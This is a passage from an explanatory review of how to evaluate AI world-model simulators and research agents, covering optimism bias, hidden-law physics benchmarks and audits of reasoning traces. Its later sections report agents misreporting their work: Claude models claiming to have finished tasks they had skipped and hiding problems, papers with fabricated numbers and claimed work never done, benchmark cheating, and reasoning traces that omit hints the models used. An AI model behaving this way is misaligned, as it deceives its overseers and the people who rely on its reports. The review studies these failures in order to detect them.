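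The training data probably explain much of this. Robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations, and usually only one action for each situation. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can fit such data just as well without using the action. Let x be the situation, a the action and f(x, a) the model's prediction. If the data always pair situation x with the action π(x), a second model can predict h(x) = f(x, π(x)) from the situation alone. It matches f on every recorded example, so it fits the data equally well. A real network may still learn to use the action, for example from similar situations.

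Optimism bias also affects comparisons between policies. Suppose a policy really succeeds in a share s of trials. If the simulator turns a share o of failures into successes and a share m of successes into failures, the simulated success rate is

s(1 − m) + (1 − s)o = o + s(1 − m − o)

If a simulator predicts success for half of real failures (o = 50%) and never predicts failure for a real success (m = 0), real success rates of 20%, 40% and 60% become 60%, 70% and 80%, as in the earlier example. Weak policies gain the most because they fail more often. Liu and colleagues found that two video models also overestimated weaker policies most, which made the gaps between policies look smaller.

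According to the formula, the simulator ranks policies correctly if o and m are the same for every policy and add up to less than 100%. If they add up to 100%, every policy gets the same score. If one policy tends to fail in ways the simulator doesn't show, its simulated success rate will be too high compared with the others.

### Training on executed failures

Xu and colleagues tried to correct optimism bias with a method called CureWM. They took successful demonstrations, changed the actions from some point onwards, and ran the altered versions. They then trained the video model further on both the runs that failed and those that still succeeded.

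The main test used Cosmos Policy, a released model that scores each action sequence by how promising it is. A score above 0.5 counted as a prediction of success. The first figure in each cell below is for the same model after an equal amount of extra training on ordinary data, and the second is for CureWM.

| Task set | Failures scored as successes | AUROC | Successes scored as failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
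| Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.50 → 0.74 | 31% → 38% |
| Spatial | 64% → 48% | 0.52 → 0.63 | 36% → 35% |
| Object | 54% → 37% | 0.47 → 0.59 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.48 → 0.49 | 99% → 99% |

All the altered training examples came from the Goal tasks, where the test included 484 failures. The model's AUROC, which measures how well it scores successes above failures, rose substantially from chance level, but the model also raised more false alarms. Its two error rates added up to 111% before the repair and 68% afterwards. By the formula above, a simulator with the earlier rates would give every policy a similar score and slightly favour the worse ones. Xu and colleagues did not test whether policy rankings improved, and a policy's ordinary failures may differ from deliberately altered actions.

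Low optimism does not by itself show that a simulator is accurate. On the LIBERO-10 tasks, the model scored only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also scored 99% of successes as failures, because it predicted failure almost every time. Changing the 0.5 threshold would not have helped much, because the AUROC was close to chance. The same caution applies to Wan 2.1, which showed 87.2% of failures correctly in MiraBench, the best result of any model. It completed only 58% of normal tasks, and Yang and colleagues warn that its poor video quality limits how often it can show a recognisable success.

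Running the altered actions also showed that 1,196 of the 1,680 altered test sequences on the Goal tasks still succeeded. When the researchers labelled every altered training sequence as a failure, the model gave real successes lower scores too, and the gap between its average scores for successes and failures fell from 0.282 to 0.103. MiraBench uses the same six kinds of alteration and assumes that they cause failure. Its alterations may be more severe, but some of the predictions it counts as optimistic could be correct.

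The kind of failure a model learns from also matters. In a separate comparison, Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 failures from altered demonstrations and another on 140 failures that a policy had produced. The gap in average scores was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the policy's own failures. This may be because an altered demonstration shows how a different action changes the outcome from the same starting point, but the two sets also contained different kinds of failure.

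The 30% figure for the Goal tasks was the best of four training runs, which ranged from 30% to 43% and averaged 38%. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations the model had never seen in any form. The outcomes came from LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator, so these results don't show that the model matches the real world.

A smaller test on a real robot arm supports the method. It included 30 failed attempts to pick up and place a cup. By an automatic measure, a model with extra training only on successes produced success-like images for 27 of these attempts, and CureWM did so for 10. Three people also rated CureWM's videos for half of the attempts. By majority vote, they found no false successes, compared with six by the automatic measure for the same videos. The test covered one robot, and CureWM's gains on the cup did not clearly carry over to a cube.

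Better prediction of failures doesn't guarantee better control. Cosmos Policy also controls the robot. On another benchmark, one version of the training reduced its successful attempts at opening drawers from 28 of 30 to 17.

*DreamTrue* avoided running altered actions by training a second model to spot visible faults, such as an object that rises without being held. Across 160 altered action sequences, using this model's scores as a reward reduced the share of videos that people judged to have faulty interactions from 48% to 6%. The reward can teach the simulator that a missed object stays on the table, but not whether a plausible-looking grip would have held, because both outcomes can look natural.

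### Testing the pump simulator on neglected pumps

The water company's simulator of pump wear could have the same fault. If crews always grease the pumps on schedule, the maintenance records contain almost no neglected pumps. The simulator may predict a healthy pump whatever the crews do, and still match the records closely. A manager who used it to compare maintenance schedules would conclude that greasing less often saves money and does no harm.

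To check the simulator, the company could take 40 pumps that are due for replacement, write down the simulator's prediction for each one, and then stop greasing half of them. It should then count how many of the failed pumps were predicted to survive, and how many of the surviving pumps were predicted to fail. A small trial can reveal a serious bias, but it can't rule out a moderate one. If ten pumps fail and the simulator predicted all ten failures, it could still miss about a quarter of such failures in general.

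## Testing reasoning on worlds whose laws only the evaluator knows

A research agent that correctly states Newton's law of gravitation may have worked it out from data or remembered it from a textbook, and its answer would look the same either way. An evaluator can tell which by building a simulated world with a different law. She lets the agent run experiments there, compares the law it submits with the one she wrote, and tests its predictions on new cases. She needs both checks because a model can predict extremely well without learning the law.

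### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them precisely, but he couldn't explain why planets move that way. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that Kepler's laws didn't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would make the same step from prediction to mechanism.

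Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from just repeating the last known position.

The team then trained the model further to predict the strength of the Sun's pull on a planet. Newton's law makes this proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. To find out what law the model was following, they took five samples of its predictions and ran a symbolic regression program, which searches for a formula that matches a set of numbers, on each. The program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the team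 ran the same program on predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the search itself worked.

Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. A learning system's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to settle on when the data would allow several. The probe has five steps:

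1. Write down the *state*, the facts that should determine everything else. For an orbit, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make many small datasets, each with its own random rule for turning the state into an output. The team made 100, with 100 examples each.
3. Train a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs. If the model works from the state, inputs with similar states should get similar outputs from copy after copy, and inputs with different states usually should not.
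5. Compare the results with those of an "oracle" that receives the state directly.

The probe doesn't measure accuracy, because 100 examples leave room for several reasonable rules. It measures which inputs the model treats as alike.

Suppose a counter starts at the left end of a line with five positions. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right" both leave it in the second position, so a model that tracks position should give them the same output, whatever rule it has just learned. A transformer trained on such sequences scored only 0.48 on this test, where 0 means no useful information and 1 is perfect, even though its top prediction for the next move was always legal. Models trained on the board game Othello often reconstructed a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Their training required them only to predict legal moves, and they had learned enough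 about the board to do that.

The orbit model did badly on the probe too. It often gave similar outputs for solar systems in very different states, and different outputs for systems in nearly the same state.

### A transformer that did represent forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this failure to how Vafa and colleagues trained the model. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring bins as no more similar than distant ones, so it had to learn from data which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it couldn't calculate distances or forces.

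Liu and colleagues instead gave the model coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions during training to make the model more robust to its own errors. They also varied the *context length*, the number of past positions the model could use.

They then searched the network with *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of its internal activations fitted to match a chosen quantity. An R² of 1 is a perfect match.

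| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions the transformer represented forces, as a Newtonian model would, but with 100 it represented the ellipse, as Kepler did. The version with 100 also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise in any one of them. Anyone who chose between the two versions by predictive accuracy would have picked the Keplerian one.

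The first result therefore reflects one way of training and doesn't show that transformers can't learn Newtonian mechanics. But the reply by Liu and colleagues has limits too. They tried a context of two because they already knew that two successive positions determine the next in Newtonian mechanics, which a scientist looking for an unknown law wouldn't know. Their simulated planets also all circled the same sun, so the model never had to learn how force depends on the sun's mass.

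Linear probes can show that a network contains information about force in an easily readable form, but not that it uses this information to make predictions. Over short time steps, the horizontal part of the force is nearly proportional to

x(next) − 2x(now) + x(before)

A model that receives two positions and accurately predicts the third probably contains all three numbers, so a probe could find the part of the force that is a simple weighted sum of them, however the model made its prediction. The total strength of the force is not such a sum, so finding it is better evidence that the model represents force. Researchers could go further by changing the activations that seem to represent force and checking whether the predicted orbit bends as it should.

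A probe also detects only what someone thought to look for, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who had never heard of gravity could have found the ellipses without knowing to look for gravity.

### Three benchmarks with hidden laws

Language models have read about Newton's law of gravitation many times, so the evaluator has to change it. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) starts with 12 known laws from different areas of physics and changes their exponents or operations, for example turning a square into a cube. It also adjusts the units of a constant so that each equation still makes physical sense. To find the altered law, the model chooses inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and receives the result. In the harder tasks, the altered law is one of several linked equations, and the model knows the others but sees only the final output.

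In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the agent releases particles in one of 22 simulated worlds. It chooses their starting positions, velocities and charges, and receives noisy measurements of their paths. The forces may change over time or come from particles the agent can't see.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveSciBench-Chem, a set of 57 simulated enzyme reactions. The agent sets four concentrations, the amount of enzyme, the temperature and the acidity, and the simulator returns the initial reaction rate. Some settings may have no effect, and the agent has to find out which.

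| Benchmark | What the agent submits | Main measure of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NewtonBench | A formula | Its form is right, whatever the values of the constants |
| DiscoverPhysics | A program and a written explanation | Squared error on new paths is below 10% of their variance, and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1 |
| ActiveSciBench-Chem | A formula for the reaction rate | Its form is right (symbolic accuracy) or its numbers are right (exact accuracy) |

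On NewtonBench, GPT-5 found the correct form of the law in 75.9% of tasks, compared with less than 6% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5's success rate ranged from 90% for easy laws on their own to 40% for hard laws inside complex systems. Even slight measurement noise sharply reduced accuracy. Giving agents a tool for running code helped the weaker models but hurt some stronger ones, which tended to settle too early on a formula that fitted well.

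In DiscoverPhysics, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% on a single attempt and 36% at least once in five. Both did worst in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible particles or extra dimensions.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives newer scores for three models with and without the team's scaffold, EpiCompass. Muse-Glimmer-30B had the best NewtonBench results, 66.5% without the scaffold and 72.1% with it. On DiscoverPhysics, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 6% of the worlds on a single attempt without the scaffold and 15% with it. The team did not test the strongest models, so these scores don't show that progress has stalled.

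The enzyme scores are harder to compare. Kabra and colleagues' system, built on the much older GPT-4o-mini, found the right form of the formula in 35% of tasks and the right numbers in 51%. Yu and colleagues report 88% for Gemini 3.7 Flash without their scaffold, but that is exact accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the model found the right form.

The gap between accurate predictions and a correct formula can be large. Kabra and colleagues also ran PySR, a symbolic regression program, on NewtonBench. Its predictions were numerically exact in 74.5% of tasks, but its formula had the right form in only 24.1%. In one task, the true law combined a restoring force with damping, and PySR added a sine wave that wasn't there. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses the enzyme benchmark but scores forecasts, rather than the formula, under new experimental conditions. That is sensible for someone who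 mainly needs to know what will happen, provided the new conditions are different enough to expose a wrong law.

### Checking what the model already remembers

A model may still use recall on an altered law by remembering the original and adding the missing part. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much models can recall before seeing any data. They gave 14 models the input and output variables for each of 118 problems from current research and asked for the best published formula. All the models reproduced the same 11 formulas, and no model reproduced any of another 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, 44% of the formulas.

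In one part of the benchmark, the team changed the structure of the published formulas and let the models query a simulator with realistic noise. GPT-6 had the highest average score, 72%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 59%. Several other models scored about 50%. But a model gets half marks for submitting the published formula without any of the new terms, so an average of 50% is weak evidence that a model discovered any of them.

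An evaluator can also vary how much background information the agent gets about the same problem, as Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) do in *PhysGym*. If the agent succeeds only when it has enough information to recognise the textbook problem, it is probably relying on recall.

### Choosing an experiment that separates two laws

Suppose the evaluator changes Newton's law so that gravity falls with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. With both masses and the constant set to 1, the true force is 1/r^1.5. An agent measures it at distances between 0.8 and 1.2 and considers two formulas:

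| Distance r | Law A: 1/r^1.5 | Law B: 0.5/r + 0.5/r² | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.398 | 1.406 | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |
| 1.2 | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.354 | 0.375 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.055 | 74% |

Within the sampled range, the two laws never differ by more than about 0.6%. If each measurement has a random error of 5%, the agent would need about 260 measurements at a distance of 0.8 for the difference to reach two standard errors, even if it knew all the constants exactly. A single measurement at a distance of 10 would be enough to tell the laws apart. Both laws would score nearly the same on held-out cases between 0.8 and 1.2, so the evaluator also needs to test them outside the range the agent sampled.

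Changing the distance wouldn't reveal every mistake. If the agent always uses equal masses, it can't distinguish m₁m₂ from the square of the average mass. With masses of 1 and 3, the product is 3 and the squared average is 4.

In Kabra and colleagues' system, a language model proposes several laws, and the system runs the experiment on which the laws' predictions differ most. Performance fell substantially on all their benchmarks when they removed this step. On NewtonBench, the strongest competing methods that also chose their own experiments needed about three times as many experiments to perform as well.

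Wiemann and colleagues tested more directly whether choosing experiments helps, by replacing the agent's choices with random ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did worse with random experiments, but open models did about equally well either way, so the experiments they chose were apparently no more informative than random ones.

### When the agent doesn't know the laws have changed

In all these benchmarks, the agent is told that there is a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, did not tell their agents this. They put agents in a simulated room with balls and boxes, let them build tools, and invited them to explore. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one physical law was different. A discovery counted only if the agent stated the law correctly and its own experiments supported that statement. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7%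 of its runs, and the other 11 models never did.

In one scene, a red ball turned blue and a blue ball turned red when they collided, and both changed back at the next collision. The balls might have been exchanging colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls. Flipping would have turned both blue, but they stayed red, as they would if they were exchanging colours.

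When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue about each scene, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. Scores from benchmarks where the agent is told what to look for may therefore overstate how often it would notice something strange during ordinary work.

The judge rejected 36% of the reports on the one scene with normal physics, because they invented altered laws or made unsupported claims about ordinary ones. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, decided that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled further on it, but the ball was already moving before each push. An evaluator should include worlds with unaltered laws, because otherwise an agent that always expects a hidden law will look better than it is.

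### What a small world leaves out

An agent that finds an altered force law has shown that it can reason from experiments to an unfamiliar formula, but not that it can do so in a laboratory, where instruments fail and experiments cost money. Wiemann and colleagues' worlds contain at most a few dozen particles, and the measurement errors are random, with no faulty sensor that always reads too high. The designers also guarantee that a fairly simple law exists, whereas real data may have no such law or may leave out the variable that matters.

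Changing an exponent also leaves most of the original theory in place, so success shows that the agent can modify a known idea, which is much easier than inventing the idea of a force. If developers train a model on many such worlds, its score may rise without any improvement in its scientific work elsewhere. Wiemann and colleagues give the same warning about training on their benchmark.

The water company could make a test closer to its own problem by simulating pumps that fail sooner the more often crews grease them. An agent that still recommends more grease is relying on what it learned in training. If the agent finds the planted rule, the company has some reason to trust it with maintenance records, but must still check the claim about grease B on real pumps.

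### Rediscovering general relativity from 1911

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. A model trained only on what was known in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. The Free Press Journal reported the proposal in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Einstein completed the theory in 1915, so the evaluator would know the answer without inventing a world. The model would also have to form new concepts, which the small benchmarks barely test.

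The result could still be hard to interpret. A later edition of an old book, an editor's footnote or a scan with the wrong date could reveal the answer. The cut-off date also matters. By 1911, Einstein had already published special relativity and argued that gravity is locally equivalent to acceleration, and mathematicians had worked out much of the geometry he would need.

The questions could also give the answer away. Someone who asks whether gravity might be the curvature of space and time has already supplied the central idea. If the model writes thousands of theories and a modern physicist picks the right one, much of the credit belongs to the physicist, so the model should have to choose its own final answer.

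Failure would also be ambiguous. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train current models, so the model might be too weak. The evaluator should first check that the model can solve ordinary physics problems from the period.

Explaining the extra 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's precession would be only moderate evidence of success, because astronomers already knew that figure and a slightly altered law of gravity could also fit it. A stronger test would be to predict how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight passing its edge. Astronomers first measured this in 1919, and general relativity predicts about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the value Einstein had calculated in 1911.

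## Auditing how an agent treated its evidence

Tests with hidden laws work because somebody already knows the answer. In ordinary research nobody does, so an evaluator also has to examine how the agent reached its conclusion. The evaluator can use the agent's reasoning trace, including its tool calls and their results, to check whether the agent tested a claim, adjusted to contrary results, and reached a conclusion that matches the data. This can expose unsupported claims, but even a careful record doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is true.

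### Turning a trace into a graph

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this for many traces at once in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They label each step as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement (an interpretation of a result), an update (a revised belief) or a commitment (settling on an answer). They then link related steps, such as a hypothesis and the test that addresses it, or a result and the judgement that uses it. A program can search the resulting graph for patterns, such as a hypothesis with no test attached.

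In this invented trace, the water company's agent is trying to explain why pumps at the eastern station keep failing:

| Step | What the agent wrote or did | Label | Link to a later step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "Water is getting into the bearings." | Hypothesis | Step 2 tests it |
| 2 | Searches 40 repair reports for water or rust | Test | Produces step 3 |
| 3 | Three reports mention either | Evidence | **None: ignored result** |
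| 4 | "Crews are probably greasing the pumps late." | Hypothesis | **No test: untested claim** |
| 5 | Compares failure rates for two greases | Test | Produces step 6 |
| 6 | Pumps on grease B failed 31% less often | Evidence | Step 7 interprets it |
| 7 | "Grease B is keeping the water out." | Judgement | Leads to step 8 |
| 8 | Recommends grease B and greasing on time | Commitment | |

Only three of the 40 reports mention water. If water were the main cause, more of them probably would, but the agent doesn't use this result in any later step. It also never checks when the crews greased the pumps, although half of its recommendation depends on that. The agent never records an update in the trace, though after step 3 it could have written that water explains only a few of the failures.

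Real traces contain similar mistakes. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. It simulated the spectrum of its leading candidate and found that one signal came from six hydrogen atoms, while the measured signal came from three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer and attributed the mismatch to simulation errors. In another run, it obtained a list of 20 possible structures that included the right one, but kept guessing without consulting the list.

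### What the study found

The study covered more than 25,000 runs by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model worked in two simple scaffolds. In ReAct, it wrote its reasoning and tool calls as a single text, and in the other, it called tools through a structured interface.

The tasks came from eight scientific domains. Four mostly require carrying out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building model surfaces for catalyst research, training programs to predict material properties, and operating an atomic force microscope. One, planning how to synthesise a molecule, requires searching through many possible routes. The other three require forming and testing hypotheses: identifying molecules from spectra, identifying dissolved ions, and working out a hidden network of resistors.

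| Share of traces that | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Contained an untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Never updated a belief | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a belief after a refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the agents carry out scientific procedures without reasoning scientifically. They also found that the scaffold mattered little. In their statistical model of task success, differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5%. But they compared only two basic scaffolds. Others, such as the one in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), require agents to record and revise their beliefs.

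### Continuing from an earlier run

The team also tested whether a good start would help. They recorded 15 runs of each task and chose tasks that the agent solved in some runs and failed in others. They began new runs with either the first one or two steps of an earlier run or all but its last one or two, and let the agent continue. The software repeated the earlier tool calls so that the agent started with up-to-date results.

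Giving agents one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise their success rate on procedural tasks such as predicting material properties. Early steps did not help agents identify molecules or ions or plan syntheses, and these agents improved only when given nearly all of a successful run. Giving agents nearly all of a failed run sharply lowered their success rate on the molecule and ion tasks, to at most 12%.

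The damage may have a cause other than bad reasoning. In the ion tasks, for example, an agent that takes over a failed analysis may have little of the sample left to test. Ríos-García and colleagues write that the poor reasoning patterns persisted even after nearly complete successful runs. But for this experiment they report only success rates, which don't show how the agents treated their evidence.

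### Why the rates are hard to interpret

A trace counts as ignoring evidence if the agent leaves even one result unused. If an agent independently had a 95% chance of using each result, a run with 20 results would still contain at least one unused result 64% of the time. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to make more tool calls, had the highest rate of ignored evidence of the three. The labelling guide also treats every tool output as evidence, however routine, which may help explain why the rate was higher for procedural tasks (82%) than for hypothesis-driven ones (60%).

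An agent has nothing to revise if its first hypothesis is right and its tests confirm it, so never updating a belief isn't always a fault.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces, including its own. Three experts checked 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of its labels and links. But it was instructed to leave out any link it was uncertain about, and a claim counts as untested, or a result as ignored, when a link is missing. The experts' agreement with the links it drew is therefore weak evidence that it rarely missed one. An agent may also change its mind without writing that down, so the lack of a written update doesn't necessarily mean its belief stayed the same.

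The pattern rates come from a sample of apparently 626 ReAct traces, not from all 25,000 runs. One passage in the appendix also gives the rate of revision after a refutation as 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, while the appendix's table gives 41% and 21%. For these reasons, the study is better evidence that these failures occur than of how common they are.

### Newer models

All three models date from 2025 or earlier. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up on newer models, but it uses different measures. It scored 119 existing runs on 12 tasks, which involved training language models, designing chips, and speeding up the training of a small model. In its method, only the result of an action the agent carried out can support or refute a claim in the agent's text.

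On the language-model tasks, GPT-5.6 repaired or explained an average of 43% of the research ideas that its evidence contradicted, and GLM-5.2 did so for 67%. These are shares of ideas, so they can't be compared with the earlier study's 26%, which is a share of traces. But they suggest that newer agents still leave many contradictions unresolved.

The agents were also too quick to conclude that they had made progress. When they called a result an improvement, it really beat the run's previous best only 16% of the time on the training-speed task and 29% of the time in chip design. On the training-speed task, repeating the same experiment changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did. As a result, 60% of the follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real.

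*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tests whether conclusions follow from the data by changing the data. For each of 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, Zhang and Li made one version of the files without the evidence for the right answer and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer.

Agents using Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the evidence contradicted the original answer, the agents followed the evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. When the evidence was missing, they reported in 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, but usually gave the original answer anyway. One agent noticed that the gene it needed to examine wasn't in the file, then chose that gene as "the only option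 left".

Accuracy falls from 95% to 41% if a correct answer counts only when the agent also responded to both changes. Keeping an answer that agrees with well-established biology can be sensible when a file looks wrong, but most runs that kept the answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. When Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names with meaningless codes on ten of the questions, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but they often relied on what they already knew instead.

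An evaluator could not have found this out from a single trace, because two agents can produce identical records on the original data and still respond differently when the data change.

### Ignoring evidence and overreacting to it

These results seem to conflict with those of Igoe and colleagues, who found that models asked for probabilities change them too much after each new result. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same overreaction in a setting closer to research. Five models chose successive batches of experiments from seven datasets in fields such as protein engineering and catalysis. The team estimated the models' beliefs from their reasoning traces and, separately, from the experiments they chose. The two estimates agreed fairly well (correlation 0.76), and both showed the models changing their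 beliefs too much, especially after the first batch of data.

Other work has found the opposite. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied models reasoning about forecasts, value-laden questions and reviews of academic papers. The models' beliefs tended to drift further in the direction they already leaned. To measure this, the team fitted the line

change in belief = M × initial belief + constant

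A rational reasoner can't predict which way new evidence will move its beliefs, so its M should be zero. A positive M means the reasoner's beliefs become entrenched, and a negative M means it overreacts to new evidence. Akke and colleagues point out that noise in the measured initial beliefs lowers M, which can make a rational reasoner appear to overreact. They corrected for this and still found overreaction. The same noise can't explain the positive values He and colleagues found, because it would have lowered them.

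The type of task may explain the difference. According to Akke and colleagues, earlier studies found entrenchment when models had a lot of background knowledge and no new data, and overreaction when they had weak data and no useful background knowledge. Their own experiments combined background knowledge with a few noisy results, and the models overreacted.

An agent can also ignore most of its results and overreact to the rest. The runs in *Open-Endedness Bench* show signs of both. On the language-model tasks, agents reached a lasting verdict on only 37% of their experiments, and on the training-speed task they often mistook noise for progress. How researchers collect a model's beliefs probably matters too, because a model that must state a probability after each result has to respond to that result, while an agent busy with a task can make its next tool call without doing so.

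An evaluator could test this by pausing a run after each result and asking a copy of the agent how likely the current hypothesis is, keeping the question and reply out of the main run so they don't affect it. If the copy's estimate changes but the trace contains no update, the labelling method has missed a change of belief. If the estimate stays the same after an important result, the agent probably did ignore that result.

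### Whether a trace reflects what produced the answer

Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. A common test is to plant a hint in a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several such tests, including one by Chen, Benton and colleagues in 2025, and reports that models often use a hint without mentioning it.

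How much an evaluator catches depends heavily on which text they read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two thirds of the cases.

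Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Boppana and colleagues found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

There is also evidence on the other side. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with hints they had to decode. Unless told to hide their reasoning, the models tended to write out the decoding even when they could have managed without it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites Zaman and Srivastava's argument that a trace may omit a hint because the trace is incomplete, and that the omission doesn't make the rest of it false. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026),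 unfaithfulness was not consistently associated with wrong answers, so an evaluator shouldn't reject a conclusion just because the trace left something out.

Most of this research uses short questions. In a long research run, an agent probably has to write down much of its analysis, because later steps depend on earlier results. But it can decide which data to exclude, or which of two methods to report, without writing out its reasoning. So the trace is probably a better guide to the main calculations than to the reasons for these choices.

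### Reports that overstate the work

An agent's final report can be misleading even when its trace is accurate. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is a first-hand account of using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large tasks that were hard to check. The models often skipped difficult parts, claimed to have finished, and played down or omitted problems. When asked directly whether they had completed the instructions, they typically admitted they hadn't.

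Their reports sometimes convinced other AI systems reviewing the work, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. This is one person's experience with unusually difficult tasks, so it can't show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) reports on 135 research papers that nine agents wrote on 15 problems. In 90 of them the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't done.

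*Beyond fabrication* (2026) separates two kinds of wrong number. A fabricated number didn't come from any experiment, while a misattributed one is a real result that the agent reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run. An evaluator can often tell them apart by searching the log for the number. If it doesn't appear and can't be calculated from other results, the agent probably made it up.

Agents don't always exaggerate. In both case studies from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents started with more marketable claims, then dropped them and reported negative results instead. They also supplied a script that reproduced every result.

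### Findings that survive an unfaithful trace

Some audit findings depend only on the agent's actions and the data, so they would hold even if everything the agent wrote about its reasoning were false.

| Finding | What it rests on | What could still make it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent ran no test of a claim | Tool calls | A missing part of the log, or evidence the agent already had |
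| A reported number doesn't match the result | The report and the logged output | A later run missing from the log |
| A claimed improvement isn't real | Logged results and repeated runs | Too few repeats |
| The answer stays the same when the data are reversed | New runs on edited data | A good reason to distrust the edited data |
| The agent ignored a result | Mostly its text, though later actions can add support | Reasoning it didn't write down |
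| The agent never updated a belief | Its text | Reasoning it didn't write down |
| The agent chose a method for the reason it gave | Its text | An unfaithful trace |

The first three depend on a complete log. Shi and colleagues compared their test for cheating, which looks only at actions, with the benchmark auditors' published rulings on 90 of the language-model runs. The test flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the auditors had found to be cheating. It missed the other because the log didn't include the script that prepared the training data. The scaffold should therefore save every command and result automatically, in a place the agent can't edit.

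In the pump trace, a complete log would show that the agent never looked up when the crews greased the pumps, but not why it didn't use the three reports that mentioned water or rust. It may have overlooked them or assumed that crews rarely write such things down. To find out whether the reports mattered, the evaluator could make two edited copies of the set of reports, one in which none mention water and one in which 30 do, then run the agent several times on each. If the agent blames water as often and as confidently with both copies, its explanation doesn't depend on the reports.

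## Scientific checks to require of research agents

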